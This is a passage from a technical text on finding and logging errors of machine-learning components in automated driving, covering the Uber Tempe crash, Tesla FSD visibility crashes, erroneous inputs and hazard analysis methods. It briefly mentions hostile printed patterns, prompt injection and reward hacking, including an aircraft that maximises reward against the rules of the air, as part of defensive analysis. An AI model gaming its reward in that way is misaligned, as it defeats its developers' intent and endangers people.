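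The system never classified her as a pedestrian, but this alone does not explain the crash, because the system could also brake for or steer around vehicles and bicycles. The changes in classification contributed more to the crash, because after each one the software stopped using the object's tracking history and so had no earlier positions to show that she was moving across the road. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would keep travelling along that lane.

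A correct prediction even 2.6 seconds before impact might have prevented the crash. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 50 metres away at that moment. The system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and increased it by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the SUV would have needed about 42 metres to stop, leaving about 8 metres for any delay in the computers or brakes.

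The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The system then began to slow the car only gradually, because its design did not allow maximum braking just to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene in emergencies, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down until about a second before impact.

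The NTSB reports that Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber made this estimate after it knew what had gone wrong.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. A test that scored each frame separately would have shown that a detected object had the wrong label, but not how the changing labels affected the path prediction. To find errors like this, engineers have to test sequences of outputs together with the tracking software that uses them.

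### Hazard contribution modes

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies the ways an ML component's outputs can lead to a hazard. These *hazard contribution modes* are distinct from failure modes, because a component can fail without causing a hazard and can contribute to one without failing.

An output can be compared with three limits. The *bounds on accuracy* set how far the output may be from a reference answer, such as a label, and still count as accurate. The *requirement* may allow a larger deviation. The *safety threshold* is the deviation beyond which the output can put the whole system into a hazardous state. The safety threshold is not necessarily the loosest of the three.

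For example, suppose the detector estimates a pedestrian's distance. Its developers count an estimate as accurate if it is within 1 metre, and the requirement allows 2 metres. With a perfect estimate, the car would stop 1.5 metres before reaching her. Each metre of overestimation uses up a metre of this gap:

- An overestimate of 0.5 metres is accurate and safe.
- An overestimate of 1.7 metres is inaccurate and unsafe, although it meets the requirement.
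- An overestimate of 2.5 metres fails the requirement and is unsafe.

If a wetter road reduces the gap to 0.3 metres, the 0.5-metre overestimate is still accurate but now unsafe, because the requirement was too loose for these conditions.

Smith and colleagues also separate *expected* from *unexpected* performance. Performance is expected if, on inputs the system requirements cover, the component does at least as well in use as it did during validation. Expected performance includes the kinds of error that developers saw during validation. If a detector missed pedestrians in 5% of validation frames, missing them in 5% of frames on the road is expected performance, even though one of those misses could contribute to a collision.

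Combining the two distinctions gives four modes, which Smith and colleagues illustrate with examples from driving and aviation:

- *Expected and accurate:* A lane-keeping component correctly measures the distance to lane markings that no longer apply, perhaps because of roadworks. The car strays into the next lane.
- *Expected with error:* Errors from the sensors and image processing make the lane markings seem further away than they are, so the car leaves its lane.
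- *Unexpected and accurate:* An uncrewed aircraft has learned to avoid collisions by maximising a reward, and it banks left because this earns a high reward. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right, and the other aircraft does so.
- *Unexpected with error:* A detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background.

Whether the "accurate" examples are accurate depends on what counts as accurate. The aircraft's left turn is accurate only in that it maximises the reward. The turn is an error by the definition used here, because the aircraft's role includes obeying the rules of the air. The lane-keeping output is also an error, because the component's role is to find the lane markings that currently apply. The category is still useful to developers, who might see nothing wrong with either output if they looked only at test scores.

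Some outputs contribute to a hazard even when they meet every requirement on the component. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe a lane tracker that extrapolates from earlier markings when it receives no new ones, and they allow this for at most 0.94 seconds. On a road without markings, the detector correctly reports none, but the car can still drift once the extrapolation becomes unreliable. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore limit the number of consecutive frames without a detected marking, whether or not a marking was present.

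The line between expected and unexpected performance depends on what the developers tested. If they had tested with enough dark-clothed pedestrians at night, they would have expected some of these misses. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds differ little in concept or in their effect on safety, but separate them because the remedies differ. Better data and training may prevent much of the expected kind, while handling the unexpected kind depends more on detection and recovery during operation.

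### Harmless errors and harmful correct answers

Suppose the detector misses a man whose head and shoulders are visible above a garden wall. A test would count him as missed. Zimmermann and colleagues would label the whole image unsafe, because their rule does this whenever the detector misses anyone in the image, wherever that person is. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian on the pavement may pose negligible risk, while missing one in the vehicle's path could be catastrophic.

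The detector's requirement covers people "on or near the car's path", so whether the missed man counts as an error depends on what "near" means. At 50 km/h, the car covers its 28-metre stopping distance in about 2 seconds. In that time an adult walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres, and a child running at 4 metres per second covers 8. If the wall has a gate close to the road, the detector may need to report the man. Without such a gate, his absence from the output is harmless, but engineers should still investigate it, because the functional insufficiency behind it could also cause the detector to miss someone in the road.

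Jia and colleagues found harmless errors in real use of the prostate tool. The tool analyses each slide separately, but a patient's diagnosis draws on many slides, so the diagnosis can still be correct if the tool misses cancer on one. In one case, the tool marked a benign slide as suspicious, but the patient had cancer in another sample, so the false alarm did not change the overall finding.

The same tool can also mislead when its answer is correct. When it classifies a slide as suspicious, it marks the point most likely to contain cancer. It also provides a *tissue map*, which fogs out the areas it classifies as unsuspicious. The tool may correctly report cancer but fog out part of the tumour, which Jia and colleagues call an under-annotated tissue map. The tool uses this map to measure the tumour, so the measured size would also be wrong. Doctors consider the extent of a tumour when deciding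 whether a patient can be monitored instead of treated, so an underestimate could affect that decision. Jia and colleagues rate both the probability and the severity of this hazard as low, partly because pathologists make the final diagnosis and are trained on such errors.

Paterson and colleagues cite the incomplete map as a hazard that nobody identified during design. According to Jia and colleagues' own account, however, the developer's hazard log already included a general entry for false quantification or grading of cancer, and the deployment team refined it into more specific hazards, including three about the tissue map.

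An earlier retrospective study gives more direct evidence that a correct answer can mislead a pathologist. A pathologist first correctly classified a slide as cancerous. The tool also reported cancer, but the point it marked was on benign tissue, and the pathologist then changed the classification to benign. A test that scored only the tool's answer for the whole slide would have counted this output as correct. The version of the tool in that study had no tissue map to show other suspicious areas. Jia and colleagues consider the hazard negligible now that the tool has one, but they would raise the hazard's severity if pathologists came to rely on the marked point and stopped searching the rest of the slide.

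## What makes an input erroneous

An output is erroneous if it fails to meet the requirements of the component's role in the system. Inputs need a different standard because the detector has to work with whatever the camera delivers. An input is erroneous, regardless of what the model does with it, if another part of the system has corrupted it, if someone designed it to make the model err, or if it falls outside the conditions for which the developers built and checked the component. For example, whether a night-time frame is erroneous depends on whether the developers trained and tested the detector on night-time images.

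Hawkins and colleagues list the complexity of the operating environment as one source of erroneous inputs. This covers both conditions that the engineers excluded from the car's operating domain and conditions that they included but that the training data covers badly. These call for different responses, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of erroneous input:

- *Corrupted:* Rain on the lens blurs the frame.
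- *Outside the operating domain:* The car, which its engineers designed for daylight, is still on the road after dark.
- *Inside the operating domain but unlike the training data:* A wheelchair user crosses the road at noon.
- *Hostile:* Someone has put up a printed pattern that makes the detector overlook people standing near it.

### Inputs that another part of the system corrupts

Most input corruption has ordinary causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions blurred camera images, sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate, and a software module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

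Blur and noise are visible in the frame, but a miscalibrated camera can deliver a sharp image. The detector can then output a perfect box, and the car can still hit someone. Suppose the camera's mount has sagged, so that the camera points one degree too low. A pedestrian 28 metres away now appears higher in the image than she should. The brake controller uses the lower edge of her box to calculate her distance and gets 42 metres. It will not start braking until she is 21 metres away, and the car will hit her at about 27 km/h. Comparing the box with a label on the same frame would not reveal the error.

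A late frame can also look perfect. If frames arrive 0.2 seconds late, a car travelling at 50 km/h is already 2.8 metres closer to the pedestrian than the image suggests. If the camera freezes while the road is empty and the software keeps delivering the last frame, the detector will keep reporting an empty road, which is correct for that frame. A time stamp can reveal both problems, but no check on the content of a single image can. Hawkins and colleagues warn that sensor data sent from other systems over an external network may slow the component's output unacceptably.

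Mismatched pre-processing means the software in the car prepares images differently from the software the developers used in training. For example, the training images may have stored red, green and blue in that order, while the camera software delivers blue first, so a red coat reaches the model as a blue one. Pre-processing belongs to the ML component, so strictly this is a fault inside the component, but the model still receives a bad input. Unlike a raindrop, the mismatch affects every frame, so testing on the car's own hardware should expose it unless the wrong colours reduce the detector's accuracy too little to notice.

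### Outside the domain and outside the data

Hodge and colleagues draw the possible inputs as nested regions. The largest contains everything the system could encounter, and the operating domain lies inside it. The model covers most of the operating domain, but the part it covers has holes where training went badly. Their example is a traffic sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it. A sign falls into one of the holes if the model fails to recognise it because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score.

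Engineers choose the boundary of the operating domain, define it in terms such as light level, speed and type of road, and can change it. The boundary of the training data depends on what the cameras happened to record, and nobody can specify it exactly. No new frame matches any training frame pixel for pixel, so calling a frame "unlike" the training data requires a measure of difference and a threshold.

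The remedies differ as well. After dark the car can stop or hand over to the driver, since nobody has claimed that it can drive itself at night. But the engineers have claimed in the safety case that it can deal with a wheelchair user at noon. They cannot exclude her from the operating domain, because they cannot keep the car to streets that no wheelchair user will cross, so they need more images, another sensor or a lower speed.

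The regions may not nest as they do in the drawing. Suppose the developers of the daylight-only car start with a detector that someone else trained on public photographs, many of them taken at night. A night-time frame is then outside the car's operating domain but similar to the training data, so an alarm that responds only to unfamiliar images might not go off.

An input unlike the training data is usually called *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. Hodge and colleagues use the term more broadly, for everything outside the operating domain and also for the holes, even though the training data may contain plenty of similar images. In their usage, an ordinary pedestrian can count as out-of-distribution because the detector failed to learn to recognise people like her. This makes the claim that out-of-distribution inputs cause errors partly true by definition. Under the narrower meaning, a model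 might still handle such inputs correctly, and engineers can test whether it does.

A *distribution shift* is a change across many inputs, unlike a single strange frame. Moving the car with the umbrella problem from the dry city to the rainy one is an example, because people carry umbrellas at dusk in both cities but more often in the rainy one. Hodge and colleagues call this a *covariate shift*. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct answer for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. In Pai's formula for the error rate, Pr(x) changes and **1**(x) does not.

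In a *concept shift*, the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change. This would happen if the engineers decided that someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian rather than a cyclist. Some of the detector's outputs would then become errors, even though the model had not changed. Checking the inputs alone could not detect this.

### When an assumption stops holding

Many erroneous inputs come from an assumption that was true during development but not in use. Hawkins and colleagues describe a component whose developers assume good lighting, perhaps because of the sensors' capabilities, the way people used earlier systems, or the images available for training. If someone then uses the system in low light, every frame is an erroneous input, even though the camera works and the software prepares each frame correctly.

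The developers assumed that the light level at the camera would stay within a certain range and that no strong light source would be in view. "Used only in daylight" records this assumption poorly, because a tunnel is dark at noon and the sun may shine straight into the lens an hour before sunset. A sensor that measures only the overall light level would detect the tunnel but not the low sun, which raises the reading.

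Other failed assumptions produce other kinds of bad input. If a heavy load in the boot tilts the car, the camera points too high, and the controller calculates that pedestrians are closer than they are. The car may then brake unnecessarily. Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to trace each violated assumption through the system safety analysis to see which hazards it affects.

People can also invalidate an assumption without knowing it exists. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for US roads but imported to the UK, and a car that takes a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its route is closed. A hospital robot can encounter different inputs in the same building if staff switch it from cleaning to delivering medicines.

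### Good and bad inputs, good and bad outputs

An erroneous input does not have to produce an erroneous output. The model is a function that returns an answer for every image, and the features it relies on may survive the change. Someone in a carnival costume may still have a recognisable head and legs, and slight blur may remove only details that the detector does not need. The detector can also miss a man in a grey coat at noon, even if the training set contains thousands of people like him. Four combinations are possible:

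| Input | Output | Example | What it means for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | A correct box for a pedestrian at noon | The car should drive normally, and any alarm is a false alarm |
| Good | Bad | No box for the man in the grey coat | Checks on the input cannot help, so the car needs another way to find him, such as a radar |
| Bad | Good | A correct box for a pedestrian after dark | Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the developers have no evidence that the next output will be correct |
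| Bad | Bad | No box for a pedestrian after dark | A check on the input can prevent harm if the car responds in time |

Suppose 10,000 frames each contain a pedestrian whom the detector should report, and 200 of these frames are erroneous inputs. The detector misses the pedestrian in 30% of the erroneous frames (60 frames) and in 2% of the other 9,800 (196 frames). A perfect input check would flag all 200 erroneous frames but catch only 60 of the 256 misses. The check is still worth having, because a miss is fifteen times as likely on an erroneous frame. But it cannot support the monitoring premise on its own, because most of the misses occur on frames with nothing wrong with them.

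The same check would raise 140 alarms on frames that the detector got right. These are false alarms if the monitor is meant to detect bad outputs, but correct ones if it is meant to detect bad inputs. Engineers should decide which it is meant to detect before they count false alarms.

Engineers may also be tempted to relax a restriction when a component gives correct outputs on bad inputs. For example, if the car has recorded a thousand correct detections after dark, they might want to extend its operating domain to the night, even though those frames may all come from well-lit streets. The records are a reason to run a proper night-time test, but they can't replace it.

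### Hostile inputs at the component and in the car

Attackers undermine the usual reasoning about error rates. Pai's formula weights each input by the probability that the car will meet it, which makes sense when weather and traffic determine what appears in front of the camera. An attacker looks for inputs on which the model is wrong and arranges for the car to meet them. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand on ordinary roads may miss nearly all of them in frames that an attacker has prepared. Engineers therefore cannot dismiss such an input just because it would rarely occur by chance. It may also be hard to recognise, because the scene can be inside the operating domain and look normal to a person.

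To cause a collision, an attacker has to do more than fool the model. An attack succeeds at the component level in every frame in which the detector gives the wrong answer, but it succeeds at the system level if the car violates a safety requirement. The two success rates can differ widely, depending on the rest of the car's design.

Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the detector in 90% of frames, and the errors are independent. If the controller brakes on a single box, the attack has to hide the pedestrian in all of the roughly seventeen frames between 40 metres and 28 metres, so it succeeds in about 17% of approaches (0.9¹⁷). If the controller instead waits for a box in three out of five consecutive frames, a vote meant to make the detector more reliable, the same attack succeeds in at least 88% of approaches.

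But the errors are probably not independent, and the effect of a printed pattern may depend more on distance. An attack that works only when the car is within 20 metres would come too late to stop the car from starting to brake, though the software would still have to keep braking after the box disappeared. An attack that works only between 40 and 25 metres would fool the detector in just 15% of the frames in a steady 100-metre approach. But if the car stops tracking a pedestrian three frames after her last box, it would not start braking until she was 25 metres away and would hit her at about 18 km/h. A researcher who reported only the share of fooled frames would rate this attack as weak.

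A convincing test therefore has to include the tracking software, the brake controller and realistic speeds, and count the approaches that end in a violation. It should also count needless emergency stops, which an attacker could cause by making the detector report a person who is not there. The distinction between component and system also applies to prompt injection, in which hostile text misleads a language model, because the harm depends on what the surrounding system allows the model to do.

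### Glare, fog and dust on public roads

An American investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, provides an example of degraded camera input in service. FSD is a driver assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a *degradation detection system*, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In AMLAS terms, this system monitors for erroneous inputs.

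The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an evaluation of FSD in October 2024 after four crash reports. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, which NHTSA published in March 2026, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes involved both a bad input and a bad output, and the monitor did not give the driver enough time to compensate.

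Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla has also said publicly that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the method or in which vehicles.

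These are concerns about a possible defect, and NHTSA has not concluded that one exists. A crash rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes without the distance driven, which NHTSA has since requested. There may also have been more than nine crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not qualify, because the car has wipers and headlights. Whether a scene produces a bad input therefore depends partly on the car's equipment.

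NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise. Another request concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which could affect whether drivers notice it.

The letter also raises the question of where FSD's operating domain ends. It quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this matches the system's intended and demonstrated capabilities. Tesla has to show that FSD can drive safely in fog if fog is inside the operating domain, or that FSD can detect fog early enough for the driver to take over if it is outside. A safety argument must settle whether fog is inside the domain to establish which evidence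 it needs.

The investigation is now an *engineering analysis* covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek (2026) describes this as the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those about individual crashes and what Tesla gave up to reduce false braking in poor visibility. The analysis was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

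## How safety analysis finds the errors, and whether it can find them all

NHTSA learned of the glare and fog crashes after they happened. Engineers who keep an erroneous behaviour log want to find such errors before they hurt anyone, and they can use methods that safety engineers developed for other machinery. Four of these methods are in common use, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) recommends all four, among others, for AI systems under ISO/PAS 8800.

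### From an error up to its effect

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers take each part of a system, list the ways it can fail (its "failure modes") and follow each one up to its effect on the whole. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied it to a system that warns a driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. For the fictional car, their steps would look like this:

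1. Divide the car into parts: camera, detector, tracking software, brake controller and brakes.
2. Write down what each part has to do. The detector has to report anyone on or near the car's path from 40 metres away.
3. List each part's failure modes, with the cause and effect of each.
4. Score the failure modes and rank them.
5. Decide what to do about the worst.

In step 3, the effect at one level becomes the failure mode at the next. For example, if the detector outputs no box for a person in the road, the controller gives no brake command and the car hits them.

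For step 4, engineers usually multiply three scores. Here each runs from 1 to 5:

| Failure mode of the detector | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of noticing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No box for a wheelchair user | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| A box around a person on a poster | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| A box that ends above a pedestrian's feet | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| A box that arrives half a second late | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

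The product is a crude guide. In this table, it ranks needless braking for a poster above an error that can make the car run into someone. On Sulaman and colleagues' scale, a frequency score of 1 stands for 0.01% and a score of 5 for 50%, so the score rises fivefold while the probability rises 5,000-fold. Their third scale, for detectability, is also reversed as printed. It gives 5 to causes that existing checks will almost certainly catch, so better checks would raise the risk number. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) avoids this by scoring the *lack* of detectability.

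Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can be applied to ML, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* concludes, but the causes of a failure are harder to identify than its effects. The medical paper lists only hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input as causes of a faulty prediction. This list seems incomplete, because a detector that misses every wheelchair user is stable, and it would be odd to call a wheelchair user an improper input.

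The method's strength is that engineers have to examine every part, even the dull ones. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) applies it only to the camera, and *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses it to rank misread signs, such as a 60 km/h limit read as 120 km/h. Because engineers consider one failure at a time, they can miss two failures that are dangerous only in combination, which is the method's main weakness.

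### Guide words

FMEA depends on someone thinking of the failure mode. A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), which the process industries have used since the 1970s, uses a fixed list of *guide words* to prompt ideas. A team picks a point in the system, such as the connection from the detector to the brake controller, and lists the attributes of what passes through it, such as the number, size and timing of the boxes. The team then combines each attribute with each guide word and asks whether the result could happen, why, and what would follow.

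| Guide word | Deviation in the detector's output | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No box for a pedestrian in the lane | The car does not brake |
| More | A box that extends below her feet | The controller underestimates her distance and brakes too early |
| Less | One box for two people walking side by side | The car may lose track of one when they separate |
| Part of | A box around her upper body only | The controller overestimates her distance |
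| Late | A box that arrives half a second late | The car travels 7 metres further before it responds |
| Other than | A pedestrian labelled as a cyclist | The car predicts the wrong path for her |

The case of two people in one box shows what HAZOP adds. A team that started from known test failures might never have considered it, because the detector did find somebody. The same guide words also apply to the detector's inputs, where "late" leads to the delayed frame and "other than" leads to a camera that keeps sending an old frame.

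The number of combinations to analyse grows quickly. Five attributes and eight guide words give 40 combinations at one connection, so a car with six connections has 240 combinations and 28,680 possible pairs of them. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes this combinatorial explosion and adds that no systematic method exists for adapting the guide words to a new field, so the result depends heavily on the team.

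Learned components leave a further gap, because the guide word "no" leads the team to consider a missing box but not which people will be missing one. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer questions that can help, although they wrote them for AI systems that advise human operators. One is whether unacceptable responses have a persistent structure, which would lead a team to ask whether the detector misses wheelchair users more often than other people. Another is how much a small change in the input changes the output. Larwood and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive.

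### From a hazard down to its causes

In *fault tree analysis*, engineers start with the event they want to prevent, ask what could cause it, and then ask the same about each cause. They join the causes with logic gates. An OR gate means any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means all of them have to occur.

Suppose the engineers add a radar that can trigger the brakes without the detector. The top event is that the car hits a pedestrian it could have avoided. This happens if the brakes fail (b), or if the detector *and* the radar both miss her. The detector misses her because of a weakness in the model (d) or because heavy rain blinds the camera (w). The radar misses her because of an electronic fault (r) or because the same rain blinds it too (w). In symbols, with ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and":

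$$b \lor \big((d \lor w) \land (r \lor w)\big) \;=\; b \lor w \lor (d \land r)$$

The right-hand side lists the smallest combinations of causes that are enough for a collision, which engineers call *minimal cut sets*. Heavy rain is enough by itself, even though the car has both a camera and a radar and so appears to need two failures. Someone doing an FMEA could easily miss this, because each sensor's row gives the effect of rain as the other sensor taking over.

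Engineers can also calculate how often the top event of a fault tree will occur from the probabilities of the events at the bottom. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses HAZOP to find the hazards and uses fault trees to derive numerical requirements for the ML component.

A fault tree covers only its own top event. The tree above doesn't cover the fictional car being hit from behind after a needless stop, so the engineers need another tree for that. Branches also end early when they reach a learned model. In ordinary software, engineers can follow a branch down to a particular calculation, but below "weakness in the model" they can usually write only the conditions in which the weakness appears, such as umbrellas at dusk.

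### Unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), in which engineers treat safety as a problem of control instead of a problem of reliable parts. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, describe four steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them.
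2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls what, and with what feedback.
3. Identify *unsafe control actions*, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in some situation.
4. Work out scenarios in which each of these could occur.

In the fictional car, the controller commands the brakes, the detector's boxes are its feedback, and the driver can overrule it. The controller also has a *process model*, its stored picture of the road ahead, which may be wrong. For step 3, the engineers go through the ways in which a command can be unsafe:

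| Brake command | Unsafe control action | Possible scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No braking with a pedestrian 28 metres ahead | The camera has frozen, so the stored picture shows an empty road |
| Given | Hard braking on an empty road with a car close behind | The detector has put a box around a poster |
| Too late | Braking starts when she is 20 metres away | The box ends above her feet |
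| Stopped too soon | The car releases the brakes while she is still in front of it | The driver's foot touches the accelerator |

In the last scenario, the engineers want drivers to be able to overrule a false alarm, so the controller releases the brakes when the driver presses the accelerator. A driver startled by sudden braking slips and touches the accelerator, and the car hits the pedestrian. The detector, controller, pedal and brakes all do exactly what their specifications require. An FMEA of these parts would have no row for this scenario, since none of them has failed.

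STPA also covers safeguards, because they control something too. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. In the car, the software that discards low-scoring boxes could discard the box around a correctly detected pedestrian.

STPA can produce many findings. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports 27 unsafe control actions for a fully automated vehicle. One of its scenarios begins with wrong signals from a remote server while the vehicle is driving too fast on a highway. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to frontier AI.

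STPA reveals less about what happens inside the detector. The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that every study it covered treated a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis. It therefore proposes an extended version, DeepSTPA, and demonstrates it on examples that include an emergency brake trained by trial and error. Without such an extension, the analysis stops at "the detector outputs no box", and engineers still need test results to learn when this happens.

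There is little evidence on which method works best. Sulaman and colleagues compared their FMEA with an earlier STPA of the same collision avoidance system and judged the results similar. But they studied only one system and assumed a simple version of its object detection, so their comparison is weak evidence about learned detectors. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) compares methods on automatic emergency braking and discusses combining them. Combining methods also seems sensible for the fictional car, because FMEA would have missed the rain that blinds both sensors, and the engineers found the accelerator scenario only when they looked at the brake command.

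### Three entries in the log

The analyses supply most of what an entry in the erroneous behaviour log needs. Here are three for the fictional car, now with its radar:

| | Wheelchair user | Frozen camera | Hidden feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Output: no box for a wheelchair user at noon | Input: the same frame arrives repeatedly | Output: a box that ends 45 centimetres above a pedestrian's feet |
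| Cause | The training images contain few wheelchair users | A bug in the camera software | A dog in front of her hides her feet |
| How it reaches a hazard | The controller has no one to brake for | The detector keeps reporting an empty road | The controller calculates 40 metres when she is 28 metres away |
| How the car notices | The radar reports an object in the lane without a matching box | The time stamp stops changing | Her calculated distance shrinks faster than the car is moving |
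| Response | It brakes for the object | It brakes to a stop | It brakes at once |
| Evidence | None yet; track tests are due next month | Engineers froze the camera 50 times on a test track, and the car stopped each time | Replays of 200 recorded approaches, in which the check missed nine |

Before the engineers thought of checking for hidden feet, they planned to reject any box whose height was implausible for a person. But if the controller places this 1.7-metre pedestrian at 40 metres instead of 28, it calculates her height as 1.79 metres, which is ordinary. Her apparent speed reveals the error. As long as the box ends 45 centimetres too high, the calculated distance is 1.43 times the true one. It therefore shrinks at 71 km/h while the car is doing 50, which would require her to be running towards the car at 21 km/h.

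The evidence row matters because the other rows can make an entry look finished when it isn't. The wheelchair entry has a check and a response, but nobody has shown that the radar detects a wheelchair from far enough away, so the engineers should treat the entry as open.

### What tests and service add

Tests reveal errors that the four methods gave engineers no reason to expect. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) show how to look for these errors systematically. Their system closely resembles the fictional car, with a learned pedestrian detector and fixed braking logic, and they ran it in a driving simulator. A program generated scenes and favoured those that led to a collision, late braking or needless braking. The researchers also varied one factor at a time. The detector consistently failed to report children with enough confidence to trigger braking,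 although its reports of adults were fairly stable. In moderate fog, it again missed the children and sometimes reported adults late.

Raw failures like these need to be grouped before they are logged, because three hundred missed frames may share one cause. Bennaceur and colleagues sorted the failures into three patterns: small pedestrians, poor contrast or clutter, and bad visibility. They also separated failures inside the operating domain from those in scenes the system was never meant to handle. The share of failing scenes is not an accident rate, because the program searched specifically for scenes that would cause failures.

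Their results also show how easily an entry in the cause column can be wrong. A larger model detected pedestrians more accurately, but braking was still late when pedestrians were close. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute this to the model's processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so the real cause was probably something else. Unnecessary braking was also more frequent with the larger model, so engineers who replace a model should recheck every entry in the log, including those they had closed.

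Tests are better at finding errors than at ruling them out. Several of the experiments used fifteen runs per setting, and an error that occurs in 18% of approaches has about a 5% chance of not appearing in fifteen independent runs.

Simulators also leave things out, such as stray reflections that confuse a sensor. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a *shadow deployment*, in which the new system runs in its real environment while an established one stays in charge. In the fictional car, the detector would process every frame while a human drove. Whenever the driver braked for someone the detector had not drawn a box around, the engineers would have a candidate for the log, and the detector's mistake would have put nobody at risk.

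Log entries for errors found in service need to include more than the frame in which the error became obvious. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to components that learn by trial and reward, says that the log must cover sequences of states. This would help expose *reward hacking*, where a component earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. The Tempe crash is a reason to keep sequences for pedestrian detectors too, although they learn differently, because the changes in label mattered more in that crash than any single label.

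### Can the engineers find every error?

In J6.2, engineers following AMLAS justify that they have identified enough of the erroneous behaviour. One objection is that streets are open environments, so no team will list everything that a detector might fail to recognise as a person. People carry wardrobes, wear inflatable dinosaur costumes and lie down in the road.

More testing does not remove the objection. Bennaceur and colleagues say they do not claim to find all possible failures, because their program can build scenes only from the elements in its grammar. Their reported experiments varied factors such as pedestrian size, clothing and weather, and more runs would not have added a wheelchair user to the scenes.

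Khlaaf recommends that engineers work through every category in the definition of the operating domain, even those that do not look risky. This guards against carelessness, but someone still has to write the categories. Bloomfield and colleagues instead have engineers record reasons for doubt, which they call *defeaters*, such as that the safety case has left certain hazards untreated. A defeater can contradict a claim, as a newly discovered error would contradict J6.2. It can also undercut the support for a claim, as would the fact that nobody on the review team had ever worked with disabled road users. Recording a doubt gives a reviewer something specific to ask about, but does not resolve it.

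Engineers can also estimate how likely the next error is to have a cause they haven't seen before. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose the engineers collect 200 cases from service in which the component missed a pedestrian and sort them by cause, and 12 of the causes appear exactly once. The probability that the next miss has a new cause is then roughly 12/200, or 6%. A figure like this would be much better support for J6.2 than "We reviewed every test failure". However, the estimate assumes that the next miss comes from the same streets and seasons as the first 200, and it leaves out every miss that nobody noticed.

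### Covering errors by their effect

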